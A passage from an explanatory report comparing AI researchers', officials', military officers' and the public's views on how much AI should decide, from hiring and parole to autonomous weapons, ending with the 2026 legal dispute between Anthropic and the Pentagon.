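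Because men made up three-quarters of the experts, the difference between male and female experts also widens the gap with the public. If half the experts had been women, about 44% of experts would have said yes, and the gap would have been about 31 points instead of 38. Even among women, experts were more than three times as likely as others to say yes.

Men and women may differ partly because they work on different subjects within AI, but that probably isn't the whole explanation. Pew's list of conferences ranged from business fairs to meetings on fairness and ethics, and people who study how AI goes wrong could well trust it less. But Bao found that male scientists expected somewhat more benefits than their colleagues even after accounting for age, broad research field, political views and news habits, though men and women did not differ clearly on risks. In the University College London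 survey, 8% of women and 4% of men named bias as their main worry.

Where experts work makes less difference, at least to their general attitudes. In Pew's survey, 63% of experts at private businesses and 55% of those at universities expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, while 54% and 45% respectively were more excited than concerned about AI in daily life. The margin of error for such comparisons is nearly eight points, so both differences are close to what chance could produce. The two groups differ much more on whether to trust the companies themselves.

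Researchers who work for companies have concerns about AI too. They were more likely than other researchers to tell O'Donovan and colleagues that the public worries too much about AI's risks, but they were also more likely to name hype as their own main worry (7% against 4%), and slightly more likely to name jobs.

Researchers also disagree about where their field is heading. About half (51%) agreed that artificial general intelligence is inevitable, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The term usually means AI that can match people at most intellectual work, but the survey didn't define it. Those who thought it inevitable were more likely than those who didn't to want AI developed as quickly as possible, but also to name an existential threat or a loss of control as their main worry (5% against 1%). Those who didn't think it inevitable were more likely to name hype (10% against 2%). Researchers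 from the two groups might therefore both oppose letting AI decide who gets parole, but for different reasons, the first because it could become too powerful and the second because it is less capable than its sellers claim.

### Knowledge or enthusiasm

Experts might be more willing to delegate because they know things about AI that the public doesn't. They might also have chosen careers in AI because they already liked it.

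The differences between tasks support the first reading. If the experts simply liked AI, they would probably have rated it highly at hiring as well as at driving, but they rated it much higher at driving. They were also more pessimistic than the public about truck drivers' jobs. 62% of experts expected AI to reduce the number of these jobs over the next 20 years, compared with 33% of the public, which is consistent with thinking that AI drives well.

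Rob Wiblin raised the second reading on the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation, when he interviewed Eileen Yam, who directs Pew's research on science and society. He suggested that people who expected AI to do harm might not have gone into the field. Yam agreed and added that those who did might not have stayed.

Selection into the field could produce the whole gap without being especially strong. Suppose that of 100,000 people, 13,000 expect to trust AI with important decisions and 87,000 do not, as in Pew's survey of the public. If 7 in every 1,000 of the first group become AI researchers and 1 in every 1,000 of the second do, the field will contain 91 people who expect to trust AI and 87 who don't. That is 51%, the same share as among Pew's experts, even if nobody's opinion changes after joining. Selection can be stronger than this sevenfold difference. People who love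 music, for example, are surely more than seven times as likely as others to become musicians.

Men and women who present at AI conferences give different answers, which is hard to explain if knowledge of AI is what matters most. Values also seem to play a part. Of the characteristics Bao examined, the one most closely linked to seeing benefits in AI was the belief that science is the best way to understand the world and produce reliable knowledge. But together, the characteristics explained only about 12% of the variation in how much benefit scientists saw.

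In Pew's survey, older and younger experts were about equally positive about AI, with 54% of those aged 45 and over and 57% of those under 30 expecting it to have a positive effect on the country. If working on AI steadily increased people's confidence in it, the older experts should have been more positive. This is only weak evidence against the knowledge account, because older people are generally warier of AI, and experience may be offsetting that.

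O'Donovan and colleagues suggest that the people closest to a technology are the most uncertain about it, and they think their results support this. It is hard to see how, since researchers were much more confident than the public about AI's benefits. Researchers may be more uncertain than the heads of AI companies, but the survey did not treat those heads as a separate group.

Some of the gap may reflect different circumstances rather than disagreement. Pew found that 76% of experts and 24% of the public thought AI was more likely to benefit than to harm them personally. Both groups could be right, since people who know how to build AI have more reason to look forward to a boom in it than truck drivers do.

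Knowledge and selection probably both contribute, but surveying each person only once can't show how much each matters. A study that followed students from before their first AI course would be more useful. If selection explains the gap, the students who enrol should already trust AI more than their classmates do, and the course should change their trust little. If knowledge explains it, the two groups should start out alike and then diverge. Researchers would have to keep questioning students who dropped out, because if the disillusioned ones left, average trust among the rest would rise even if nobody had changed their mind.

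Researchers could avoid the problem of who chooses to enrol by offering several months of training to a random half of a group of ordinary adults and seeing whether their answers moved towards those of the experts. They could also eventually check old forecasts against employment figures to see whether the experts or the public better predicted how AI would affect truck drivers, although being right about that would not make someone right about whether a person or a machine should decide parole.

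### Views since the arrival of AI agents

These figures predate today's AI agents. The experts in the Pew and University College London surveys answered in 2024, and the scientists Bao surveyed answered in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. A search found no 2026 survey asking AI researchers how much autonomy AI should have. Their views could have moved in either direction, since agents have given people more reason to delegate and more chances to see what happens when a machine acts on a mistake.

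Software developers are the nearest substitute. Most are not AI researchers, but many work with agents that write and change code. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) reports an exploratory survey that asked developers about giving these agents more autonomy. About two-thirds of the roughly 175 answers concerned reliability, such as whether the agent does the work correctly and checks it. Of all the answers, 59% asked for at least one of three safeguards: limits on what the agent can do, a way to see what it is doing, or a way to undo its actions. One developer wanted to control exactly what an agent could access, change, delete or deploy, without supervising every action.

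That developer would give up approving each step in return for firm limits set in advance. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) proposes something similar. It argues that people can't approve every action as agents carry out longer chains of them. People should instead make decisions at set points, chosen according to how risky and reversible an action is, and relax the requirements as an agent proves reliable. The document sets out research priorities and doesn't show how many researchers agree. But if many do, they are moving away from the public, since most participants in the Global Dialogues wanted agents in high-stakes settings to ask first.

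A survey could test this fairly easily. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026) asked developers to say in their own words which parts of their work they did not want AI to handle, and why, then placed the answers on a five-level scale of autonomy. The questionnaire took 10 to 12 minutes. With few changes, it could ask AI researchers and the public about hiring, loans and parole.

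## What civilian officials say, and how little they have been asked

Suppose a city is considering buying software that scores reports of child neglect by how urgent they look. The city council can ban it, allow it or attach conditions. If the council allows it, the head of children's services picks a product and signs the contract. Later, a caseworker with nine open reports sees a low score for a family that worries her and has to decide whether to visit.

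These people are all officials, but they make different decisions and have different things to lose. The councillors may never see a score. The head of service is responsible for the cost and for results across thousands of families, while the caseworker is responsible for individual mistakes, including any she makes by overruling the software. She might want the final say because she knows the family, or be glad to leave it to the software so that nobody can blame her.

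Most of the evidence on legislators and managers comes from American local government, where officials both regulate AI and decide whether their own offices use it. Surveys of front-line staff mostly measure how much they use AI, not how much they think it should decide.

### Cars, surgery and prison sentences

*What influences attitudes about artificial intelligence adoption* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2021) surveyed 690 US local officials in October 2020 and weighted their answers to represent local officials nationally. Respondents were between 55 and 60 years old on average, and a third were women.

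On a five-point scale, policy support averaged 3.14 for self-driving cars and 2.96 for autonomous surgery. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that officials favoured the cars more, but their paper describes 1 as "strongly support" and 5 as "strongly oppose", which would mean officials opposed the cars more. That description is probably a mistake, because it would also mean that officials who worried about biased algorithms supported both technologies more than those who didn't. Either way, both averages are within 0.15 points of the midpoint, so officials as a group were neither for nor against either technology.

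The survey also asked whether officials would ride in a self-driving car. Support for the technology matched willingness to ride for 51% of officials, exceeded it for 39%, and fell below it for 10%. In surveys of the public about loans, by contrast, more people were willing to let AI decide their own application than approved of it for everyone.

Horowitz and Kahn offer two explanations for the officials' answers. Their reluctance to ride might reflect what they really think, in which case their policy answers overstate their support. Or they might be nervous as passengers but trying to keep an open mind as regulators. Some may also be reluctant to ride because they like driving.

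Officials leaned much more clearly for or against some other uses of AI. Net support (the share in favour minus the share against) was +45 points for planning for natural disasters, +20 for surveillance of criminal suspects and +18 for responding to emergency calls. It was −25 for choosing and promoting local officials, −27 for monitoring the general population and −32 for decisions about prison sentences. More officials also opposed than supported using AI to decide who gets an organ transplant.

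The low figures for sentencing and transplants resemble the public's reluctance to use AI in parole and medical priority. But the questions didn't specify how much autonomy the AI would have, so "decisions about prison sentences" could mean a risk score that a judge reads or a machine that passes sentence. The item on jobs is also unusual because it was about jobs like the respondents' own.

Officials who used AI more tended to support it more, although use was defined broadly enough to include watching films or listening to music recommended by services such as Netflix. Officials with no experience of AI were especially likely to mention control when explaining their views on self-driving cars. They made up 40% of respondents but 60% of those who gave this reason. They were less likely than others to mention control when explaining their views on surgery, so the wish for human control doesn't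 seem to come simply from knowing little about AI.

### Support for regulation and doubts about readiness

Local US officials' support for regulating AI rose after ChatGPT appeared in November 2022. Hatz and colleagues (2025), in *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI*, surveyed 524 local elected officials in 2022 and 504 in 2023. The share who supported government regulation of AI rose from 56% to 74%. The margin of error for a change between samples of this size is about six points, so chance is unlikely to explain the rise. Public concern about AI also rose over roughly the same period.

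Fewer officials backed particular rules. About 55% supported rules for AI in courts, and 52% supported audits of AI used in hiring. Only about a third of the sample, or roughly 170 people in one wave, saw each proposal, so the margin of error is seven or eight points and neither figure is clearly a majority. The figures also don't show who officials think should have the final say, because a council could require yearly audits of a hiring system and still let it reject applicants by itself.

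Just over half of the officials said they did not feel adequately informed to make decisions about AI. This is worrying because their jobs may require such decisions, but their answer may also be more realistic than the confidence of the daily AI users in the National AI Opinion Monitor.

### What MPs think would persuade MPs

Teneo's *Persuasion with Precision* (2026) provides the most recent evidence on national legislators. It reports surveys of 102 British members of parliament (MPs), 502 technology professionals and 2,004 adults, all conducted in January or February 2026. Its main conclusion, that the technology industry misjudges its audiences, is convenient for Teneo, which sells communications advice to companies. But Teneo publishes its arguments in full and the details of its statistical tests, so readers can check much of the work.

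MPs in the survey chose which arguments for and against AI would be most persuasive "to MPs". They weren't asked what they themselves thought of those arguments, or how much AI should decide. An MP could therefore choose fraud as the best argument against AI because she thought it would frighten her colleagues, even if it didn't worry her.

The question closest to levels of autonomy was which reassurance about AI the MPs found most persuasive. A third chose the argument that AI will probably change more jobs than it replaces, and a quarter chose the argument that a "human in the loop" will remain, subject to the same law and democratic oversight as today. The other four options got between 6% and 14% each. With 102 respondents, each of the two leading figures has a margin of error of about eight points, so either argument could be the favourite. The wording did not specify whether the human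 would approve each decision or only watch.

Teneo compares the three groups more freely than its questions justify. It asked MPs to predict their colleagues' reactions but asked the public for their own opinions. It found that 59% of MPs picked a safety or security argument as the most persuasive case against AI, and that 47% of the public named a safety or security problem as AI's most important drawback. Teneo concludes that political concern reflects public concern, but because the questions differed, the 12-point difference does not measure a gap between the two groups' views.

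The technology professionals had to guess which arguments would work on MPs and on the public. Only 18% picked the jobs argument as the best reassurance for MPs, about what random guessing would produce. But that argument counted as correct only because it was the MPs' most common guess about what would reassure one another, and it led narrowly. The professionals are also a poor proxy for AI researchers, since they included IT support staff and people in marketing. Three-quarters of the professionals agreed that even top decision-makers like MPs don't really understand AI.

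### Pro-AI arguments tested on the public

In an experiment in the public part of the study, the polling company FocalData randomly divided the adults into six groups. Five groups each read one argument for AI, about 150 words long, and the sixth read nothing. Everyone then said whether they supported the increasing use of AI in the UK. The table leaves out people who answered "don't know".

| Argument | Support for increasing use of AI |
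|---|---|
| None | 45.2% |
| AI will make Britain a global success | 47.8% |
| AI can make us all better off | 45.5% |
| AI will revolutionise public services | 55.6% |
| AI will transform everyday life | 52.0% |
| AI can be safe and responsible | 45.3% |

The argument about public services raised support by about ten points. With about 325 people in each group, the true effect could be anywhere from 3 to 18 points, but it is unlikely to be zero. The argument about everyday life raised support by almost seven points, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. Teneo therefore overstates the result when it says that only the public services argument changed minds.

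The argument that worked described AI as an assistant that speeds up diagnosis, helps manage waiting lists and takes on paperwork so that nurses and police officers can do what only they can do. When asked what they liked, readers most often mentioned shorter waits in the National Health Service, and 17% mentioned AI supporting professionals rather than replacing them. Readers who came to support this kind of AI may not support AI that decides who waits.

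More surprisingly, the safety argument made no difference, even though 63% of its readers found it believable and its promise that humans would stay accountable for big decisions is close to what the public asks for in other polls. Readers may have already assumed this, or the opening lines about people's concerns may have cancelled out the reassurance that followed. People may also require accountability without seeing it as a reason to want more AI. Participants answered right after reading, so the experiment can't show how long any effect lasts.

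### Staff who already use AI

Front-line staff have often started using AI without waiting for legislators or managers. Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues surveyed 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries in March 2025 for *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (2026), and found that 74% had used AI at work. In the European Union, 65% had used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI.

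Most of this use does not change who makes the final decision. More than 70% of those using generative AI wrote emails with it, and work directly with the public was among its less common uses. Systems that support decisions, such as those that sort patients by urgency, were less widespread. Between 25% and 32% of respondents in Britain, the EU and the United States had used one, compared with 62% in South Africa. Esnaashari and colleagues used an opt-in sample and did not weight the results, so the true figures for public sector workers may be lower.

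Judges are unusual because they work alongside the software and also have the final say by law. In late 2025, researchers at Northwestern University invited 502 randomly chosen US federal judges to take a survey, and 112 replied. More than 60% of respondents had used generative AI in their judicial work, but fewer than one in four did so daily or weekly, according to LawNext's *Survey finds majority of federal judges have used AI in their work* (2026). Using AI for a task such as summarising a long filing does not mean a judge would let it rule on the case. The researchers concluded that judges need more training and clear policies, according to Northwestern Engineering's *Federal Judges Report Broad Adoption of AI Tools* (2026). Judges in a separate survey, *Surveying Judges about artificial intelligence*, also wanted training, but they were less open to changes in how they write judgments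 or in their role in society.

In an experiment reported in *Why Do Civil Servants Delegate*, König and Weißmüller (2025) asked 300 German civil servants whether they would delegate the counselling of clients to AI. Respondents chose repeatedly between options with varying features, so the researchers could estimate how much each feature mattered. The AI's ability to serve clients well mattered most, ahead of efficiency and social norms. This counts against the suspicion that civil servants mainly want less work, although people who know they are being studied may try to look public-spirited.

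### The same experiment on officials and citizens

The best comparison of officials with the public comes from Finland. *Algorithmic governance* (2025) reports an experiment in which 842 top-level public administrators and a representative sample of 3,245 citizens judged the legitimacy of automated decision-making in child protection services. The researchers randomly varied how transparent the algorithm was and how much discretion a person had over the decision. Both groups saw the process as more legitimate when the algorithm was more transparent and when a person had more discretion, but the effects were larger among the administrators.

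*AI in the Public Eye*, an earlier summary of the project, predicted that citizens would be more reluctant than civil servants to delegate decisions to an algorithm, because citizens presumably know less about AI. It also predicted that citizens would care more about transparency. The second prediction failed, and the first is hard to reconcile with the finding that human discretion had a stronger effect among administrators than among citizens.

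This finding doesn't refute the first, because a group can care more about human discretion and still be more accepting of full automation. Suppose citizens rated the legitimacy of a fully automated process 3 out of 7 and a process with human discretion 3.5, while administrators rated them 4 and 5. Discretion would raise the administrators' rating by twice as much, but they would still rate full automation higher than citizens did. The finding shows that senior officials put at least as much weight on a person's involvement as citizens do, but it doesn't show which group would let the machine do more.

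Alon-Barkat and Busuioc (2021), in *Human-AI Interactions in Public-Sector Decision Making*, also ran similar experiments on citizens and civil servants, in the Netherlands. They tested how people use an algorithm's advice, not what they approve of. Citizens tended to follow advice selectively, when it fitted stereotypes about the person concerned, but the 1,345 civil servants did not. However, the civil servants took part shortly after a scandal in which Dutch authorities had relied on a discriminatory algorithm in childcare benefit cases, and Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that this had made them more alert to bias. The difference may therefore reflect timing more than profession.

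In China, *Enhancing Citizen-Government Communication with AI* (2025) surveyed 220 citizens and 214 civil servants about the quality of AI-assisted replies to the public's messages, not about how much machines should decide. The two groups also overlapped, since 18 of the citizens worked for the government or a public institution.

A small Spanish survey came closest to comparing AI researchers, officials and the public. *Attitudes and perceptions regarding algorithmic judicial judgement* (Pérez Domínguez and Simón Castellano, 2023) asked three groups about using algorithms in court: people with legal knowledge, people with knowledge of AI or data analysis, and people with neither. It covered both tools that work alone or play a decisive part and tools that assist a person. The table shows how many people in each group accepted the tools in criminal cases, averaged over tasks from answering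 routine queries to deciding the verdict. The numbers of people are calculated from the published percentages.

| Group | People | Accept tools that work alone or are decisive | Accept tools that assist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither kind of knowledge | 27 | 4 | 7 |
| Knowledge of AI or data analysis | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Legal knowledge | 44 | 0 | 11 |

Some of these results depend on very few people. The 83% of the AI group who accepted tools that work without human control were five people, while none of the lawyers accepted such tools. The AI group's apparent preference for less human control over more depends on two people's answers. The researchers sent the survey to more than 800 judges, but only about six responded.

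### Between researchers and the public, or outside them

The Finnish administrators responded more strongly to human discretion than citizens did, and the Spanish respondents with legal training were less willing than laypeople to accept tools that work alone. If these results hold more widely, officials may be further from researchers than the public is, at least on decisions within their own profession, even though their knowledge of AI might suggest a position between the two. Professionals might feel this way because they have seen how often cases don't fit the rules, or because they want to keep their jobs.

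Officials' views on regulation look similar to those of the other groups. Most local officials supported it in 2023, and in 2024 most American AI experts and most of the public worried more about too little regulation than too much. All three groups had doubts about AI in sentencing and parole, but the officials' doubts, from 2020, were about using it at all, while the experts' doubts, from 2024, were about its ability. We can't rank the groups from these answers.

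For most officials, there is no survey data to compare. A search found no survey in which members of a national legislature were asked whether they would let AI make a particular consequential decision alone, and none in which sizeable samples of officials, researchers and the public were asked the same question about levels of autonomy. Managers have been surveyed least. The Finnish administrators are probably the closest to them, but their answers were about legitimacy. Nobody seems to have asked heads of children's services whether they would buy software that closes a case without a caseworker reading it.

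## Officers, publics and researchers on autonomous weapons

Military officers are among the few officials who have answered detailed questions about machines that act on their own. Pollsters have asked the public about autonomous weapons for more than a decade, and academics have asked AI researchers. The three groups answered different questions in different years, so the results can't show how far apart the groups are, but they do show what each group objects to.

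### Weapons that choose targets and systems that advise

*Algorithmic Aversion?* (Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka 2023) defines an autonomous weapon as one that selects and attacks targets without further human input once someone has launched it. A drone that flies and lands by itself doesn't meet this definition if a pilot decides what it hits. The Israeli Harpy, which searches for enemy radar signals and dives into their source, does meet it. Once the Harpy has found a target that fits its programming, the people who launched it can't call it off.

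A decision-support system suggests options that a person can accept or reject. The American Maven Smart System, for example, helps to identify targets. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) report in *What is Human in Judgment?* that 20 people in one US Army corps, using Maven, matched a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people during the Iraq war. In the 2026 war against Iran, US forces reportedly used Maven to give commanders information in minutes rather than the hours or days it once took. An officer who receives targets at that speed has the final say over each one but may have little time to consider it.

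### What makes senior officers trust a machine

In October 2023, nearly 100 officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges, which train future generals and admirals, took part in a conjoint experiment. In such experiments, people judge options whose features vary at random, which shows how much each feature affects their judgments. For *AI, trust, and the war room*, Lushenko (2026) gave each officer nine descriptions of a new AI technology that the US Army was using in a large war against an equally powerful enemy. The officers rated their trust in each from 1 to 5, and Lushenko converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale.

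| Feature | Effect on trust |
|---|---|
| Civilian deaths | 0.31 lower with the most deaths than with the fewest |
| Precision | 0.11 higher at maximum than at moderate precision |
| Autonomy | 0.09 lower if fully autonomous than if a person shares control |
| Regulation | 0.09 higher under international rules than under none |
| Purpose | 0.07 higher for collecting intelligence than for strikes |
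| Contribution to the mission | 0.05 higher if high than if medium |
| Soldiers saved | Lowest when the technology saved the fewest |
| Platform (ground, air or space) | No clear effect |
| Other countries using it | No clear effect |

Officers' trust averaged 0.68 when a person and the machine shared control and 0.59 when the machine was fully autonomous. The drop was sharper for strikes. One officer wrote that "AI should not have the final GO/NOGO decision". But officers also trusted technology less under full manual control than under shared control.

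The officers also did not reject autonomy outright. A score of 0.59 is about 3.4 on the original five-point scale, slightly on the side of trust. Civilian deaths affected their trust more than three times as much as autonomy did. If the effects simply add up, officers would trust an autonomous system that killed very few civilians more than a supervised one that killed a great many.

Whether China or Russia also had the technology made no clear difference, which is surprising because people often cite rivalry with them as a reason to build such weapons. Lushenko emphasises the officers' wish for international oversight, but trust was almost the same under international rules (0.67) and American ones (0.66). The officers seem to have cared more about whether rules existed than about who wrote them. Lushenko notes that an earlier study by Kreps and colleagues found that regulation did not affect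 public support, although precision and human control raised it.

Lushenko defines trust as expecting a technology to perform reliably, so an officer could trust the Harpy to find radars and still think nobody should use it. He also presents the results as evidence about advice on strategy, such as whether to escalate a crisis, but his scenario described an army using the technology in a war. He argues, plausibly, that officers apply similar standards at every level of command, but his experiment didn't test this.

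The officers were also a convenience sample, as Lushenko acknowledges in an article for the Modern War Institute, and younger soldiers may think differently. A month later, he gave the experiment to nearly 500 members of the Reserve Officers' Training Corps, which trains university students to become officers. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower precision, particularly when the technology contributed most to the mission.

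### Cadets and the public identify aircraft

Officers' stated trust in machines may not match how they use a machine's advice. They might rely on it more than its accuracy warrants (automation bias) or reject it even when they know it is at least as accurate as a person's (algorithm aversion). Over-reliance is dangerous because machines make mistakes, as when the Patriot air-defence system mistook friendly aircraft for enemy missiles. Rejecting good advice can be just as deadly. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system on the warship USS Vincennes correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew overrode it and shot the plane down.

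In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues tested 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 people aged 25 or under who had attended university, taken from a 2022 public survey in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly aircraft from enemy ones by the shape of their wings, wing tips and tails, then had seven or ten seconds to classify each of ten aircraft. After most answers, an AI algorithm or a human analyst gave them a recommendation, which was right or wrong at random, and they could then change their answer.

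People showed automation bias if they switched to a wrong answer from the AI, and algorithm aversion if they didn't follow a right one. The analysis covered only the five easier aircraft, where people could check the AI's advice by looking.

Cadets switched to a wrong answer in 3.9% of the trials with AI advice, and the public did so in 9.0%, including trials in which the AI was right. When the AI was wrong, the rates were about 8% for cadets and 18% for the public, after adjusting for differences such as sex, age and knowledge of AI. Cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change an answer if they had read that the adviser, human or machine, had been tested extensively. That information made almost no difference for the public.

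Kahn and colleagues suggest that military training and experience with AI help cadets to judge when to rely on a machine. But the cadets may simply have been better at recognising aircraft, and people who are sure of an answer have less use for advice. In practice, the cadets got 77% right, while the public got 52%, close to chance. The difference between the groups remained after adjusting for practice scores, but five practice aircraft are a rough measure of skill. The cadets also attended an American academy, were mostly men, and answered three years later than the public, after ChatGPT had made AI familiar.

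Algorithm aversion was almost equal, at 44.4% of trials for cadets and 45.1% for the public. Kahn and colleagues conclude that both groups were much more likely to discount good advice than to accept bad advice, but the aversion figures are probably inflated. By design, AI advice should have appeared in about 1,560 of the public's easier trials, but the published total is 1,592, so it seems to include trials in which the AI agreed with the participant's first answer. If so, participants who kept a correct answer after the AI agreed with it were counted as averse to algorithms.

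A cadet sample can't show how experienced officers behave. These cadets were students of about 22 who earned a small amount of course credit for a survey that typically took 12 minutes, and none of them were tired or under fire. Earlier research has found that automation bias is more common when a system is consistently accurate, but the AI in this experiment was right only about half the time. An operator who has watched a system get 500 targets right may be much less careful with the next one. The experiment also didn't test whether cadets would let a weapon choose its own targets.

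### How the risk of error changes public opinion

Rosendorf, Smetana and Vranka asked 999 American adults in June 2022 to imagine a United Nations-backed force fighting the insurgent group Boko Haram in Nigeria. The commander could strike a suspected training camp in a village with a remote-controlled drone or an autonomous one. Participants read different information about the risk of mistaking civilians for insurgents, then said which drone they preferred. In the table, the 7% for the group that read nothing about relative risk is the published figure, and the other percentages are estimates from the published odds ratios.

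| Risk to civilians | Preferred the autonomous drone |
|---|---|
| Not compared | 7% |
| Equal for both drones | About 13% |
| Slightly higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 60% |
| Much higher for the remote-controlled drone | About 65% |

A small advantage in accuracy was enough to raise support for the autonomous drone from a tiny minority to a majority. People were apparently reluctant at first partly because they assumed it would make more mistakes. A separate sample of 300 Americans estimated the risk of misidentification, on average, at about 55% for the autonomous drone and 37% for the remote-controlled one. Yet even people who thought the risks were roughly equal tended to prefer the remote-controlled drone. About a third of participants still chose it after reading that it was much more likely to hit civilians. They may have objected to autonomous killing regardless of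 its accuracy, or not believed the figures.

Another group read that the risks were equal and that officers in the chain of command would be held accountable for any unlawful killing of civilians. This made no significant difference. The result is hard to reconcile with the view that the public mainly wants somebody to be answerable, since 57% of another sample thought legal accountability would be harder to establish for an autonomous drone. But an officer can be held accountable for a strike without having chosen who dies in it. Participants were also judging an attack on strangers, and might care more about accountability when the decision is about them, such as whether they get a loan.

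Some critics of autonomous weapons argue that being killed by a machine violates human dignity. Most Americans in the same sample (71%) saw no difference in dignity between being killed by the autonomous drone and by the remote-controlled one, although 41% thought killing by a computer program was less ethical. In a follow-up survey, participants in the main experiment who cared more about dignity were more likely to prefer the remote-controlled drone. But many were willing to set that concern aside when the autonomous drone was less likely to hit civilians.

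People who oppose these weapons describe their reasons differently when they choose from a list. In a 2020 survey by the polling company Ipsos, 66% of opponents said that letting machines make lethal decisions would cross a moral line, 53% said the weapons would be unaccountable and 42% worried about malfunctions. *Algorithmic Aversion?* found that accuracy mattered most, but it was also the easiest of these concerns to vary, because people can be told that a drone makes fewer mistakes but it is still a machine.

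Other studies show that opinion depends on the circumstances. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (2025), a review of earlier surveys, describes a 2015 American experiment in which 61% supported autonomous weapons that protected US soldiers and worked better than the alternatives. Only 41% supported them for attack when they worked no better. A 2024 study in Japan found no significant preference for remote-controlled weapons over fully autonomous ones.

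Many American experiments have used terrorists as the target, which might have inflated support for autonomous weapons. In *Does the public support the usage of autonomous weapons?*, Rosendorf, Smetana and colleagues report a newer experiment in the United States, Brazil, Germany and China that varied both the enemy and the risk. Making the enemy a terrorist group rather than an aggressive state had no significant effect on support. Information about risk changed opinion in a similar way in all four countries, although support was higher in China.

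### Six military uses in nine countries

*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) reports the broadest recent survey, in which 9,000 people rated how appropriate they found six uses of military AI, from reading satellite images to killing. They used a scale from 1 (not at all) to 7 (completely). The survey was conducted online in January 2026, with 1,000 participants each in the United States, China, Taiwan, the United Kingdom, France, Germany, Italy, Spain and Finland.

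| Intended level of automation | Non-lethal use | Lethal use |
|---|---|---|
| Decision support | Find enemy supply routes in satellite images | Identify potential targets for future air strikes |
| Human in the loop | Recommend safe evacuation routes | Suggest attack options during combat |
| Autonomous | Control drones that disrupt enemy communications | Detect and destroy enemy units without human intervention |

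In every country, people rated the non-lethal uses higher on average than the lethal ones, and the autonomous lethal system lowest of all. But even that system had an average below the middle of the scale only in the United Kingdom, at 3.89. (The paper gives the midpoint as 3.5 in one place, but on a scale from 1 to 7 it is 4.)

People can find an autonomous weapon acceptable and still prefer an alternative, which could explain why these ratings seem at odds with the 7% of Americans who preferred an autonomous drone. The nine-country survey offered no remote-controlled alternative. It also described a defence system, and people would probably have given lower ratings to an autonomous weapon built for attack.

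Jungherr and colleagues find that support falls more sharply with full autonomy when the use is lethal. That is believable, but the wording of the questions exaggerates the contrast. Only the lethal item included the words "without human intervention", so participants could have imagined a person supervising the drones that disrupt communications. The middle level of autonomy is also unclear, because an AI that suggests attack options is still only advising.

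People who saw more benefits in AI were much more supportive of its military use. Each extra point on the seven-point scale of perceived benefits was associated with 0.45 points more support, averaged across the six uses, compared with 0.17 points for each extra point of readiness to use military force. Average support was almost unrelated to how strongly people agreed that machines should never make life-and-death decisions without human control, or agreed with similar statements. Those who agreed more strongly were less supportive of the autonomous lethal system, but perceived benefits predicted support for that system far more strongly.

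Jungherr and colleagues infer that everyday experience of AI may shape opinion more than fear of killer robots. But the survey measured beliefs about AI's benefits to society, including whether it would help governments manage crises, which is close to a military use.

More oddly, people who saw greater risks in AI were also slightly more supportive of military AI. Jungherr and colleagues suggest that these people may think their country must not leave a dangerous technology to its enemies. Another possibility is that some people choose high numbers whatever the question. That could also explain why, contrary to the researchers' prediction, people with more confidence in international rules were more supportive. If so, the survey understates how much moral objections reduce support, because these people would give high ratings to both the objections and the weapons.

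### AI researchers' views

The evidence on AI researchers is older. Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, found that machine-learning researchers overwhelmingly opposed other researchers working on lethal autonomous weapons. They were less opposed to other military work, particularly logistics. Officers and the public are also more comfortable with non-lethal uses.

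However, the researchers answered a question about building weapons, while the officers and the public answered questions about using them. A researcher might want her colleagues to stay out of weapons work because it would damage the field's reputation, and still think an army should use an autonomous system that spares civilians. The researchers also answered in 2019, long before AI systems like Maven helped choose targets in Iran, so their answers are a poor guide to what researchers think now.

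### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the Pentagon fought in court over limits on military use. The two had signed a $200 million contract in July 2025. Anthropic loosened its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited the use of Claude for "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans", according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026).

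In January 2026, Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered it to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. On February 24, he gave Anthropic three days to accept such a term, and the company refused. On March 3, he declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk", and days later the department ordered Anthropic's products removed from its systems within 180 days.

The Pentagon's central reason was that it need not depend on a supplier whose restrictions could interfere with essential operations, as Eastman (2026) explains in *Appeals Court Rules that Pentagon Can Label Anthropic a 'Supply Chain Risk'*. A commander would find it hard to plan around software that might be unavailable for a lawful mission. The Pentagon's demand that Claude be available for all lawful uses doesn't show that it intended to let Claude choose targets, and US policy already requires human oversight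 of the use of force. When Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused the demand, he said that current AI models were not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but he did not say that such weapons would always be wrong.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the government had relied on two separate legal designations, as Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) explains. In late August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck one down. She ruled that the government had failed to show that Anthropic threatened national security, according to TechSpot's *Judge strikes down Anthropic blacklist, says government retaliated over Pentagon criticism*. She also ruled that the government had unconstitutionally punished the company for protected speech, according to CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished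 AI firm Anthropic*.

On September 25, a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The majority found "ample support" for the department's view that continuing to build Claude into its systems was a national security risk. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gave Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors and that he had not given the notice and chance to respond that Congress required, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The request was still pending on November 20, when Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, predicted that the court would probably grant it.

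The rulings concerned free speech and procurement law, so they did not settle whether a machine should choose targets. Officers at the war colleges trusted technology less when it was fully autonomous and more when it was regulated, so the Pentagon's position is not a reliable guide to what its officers think.

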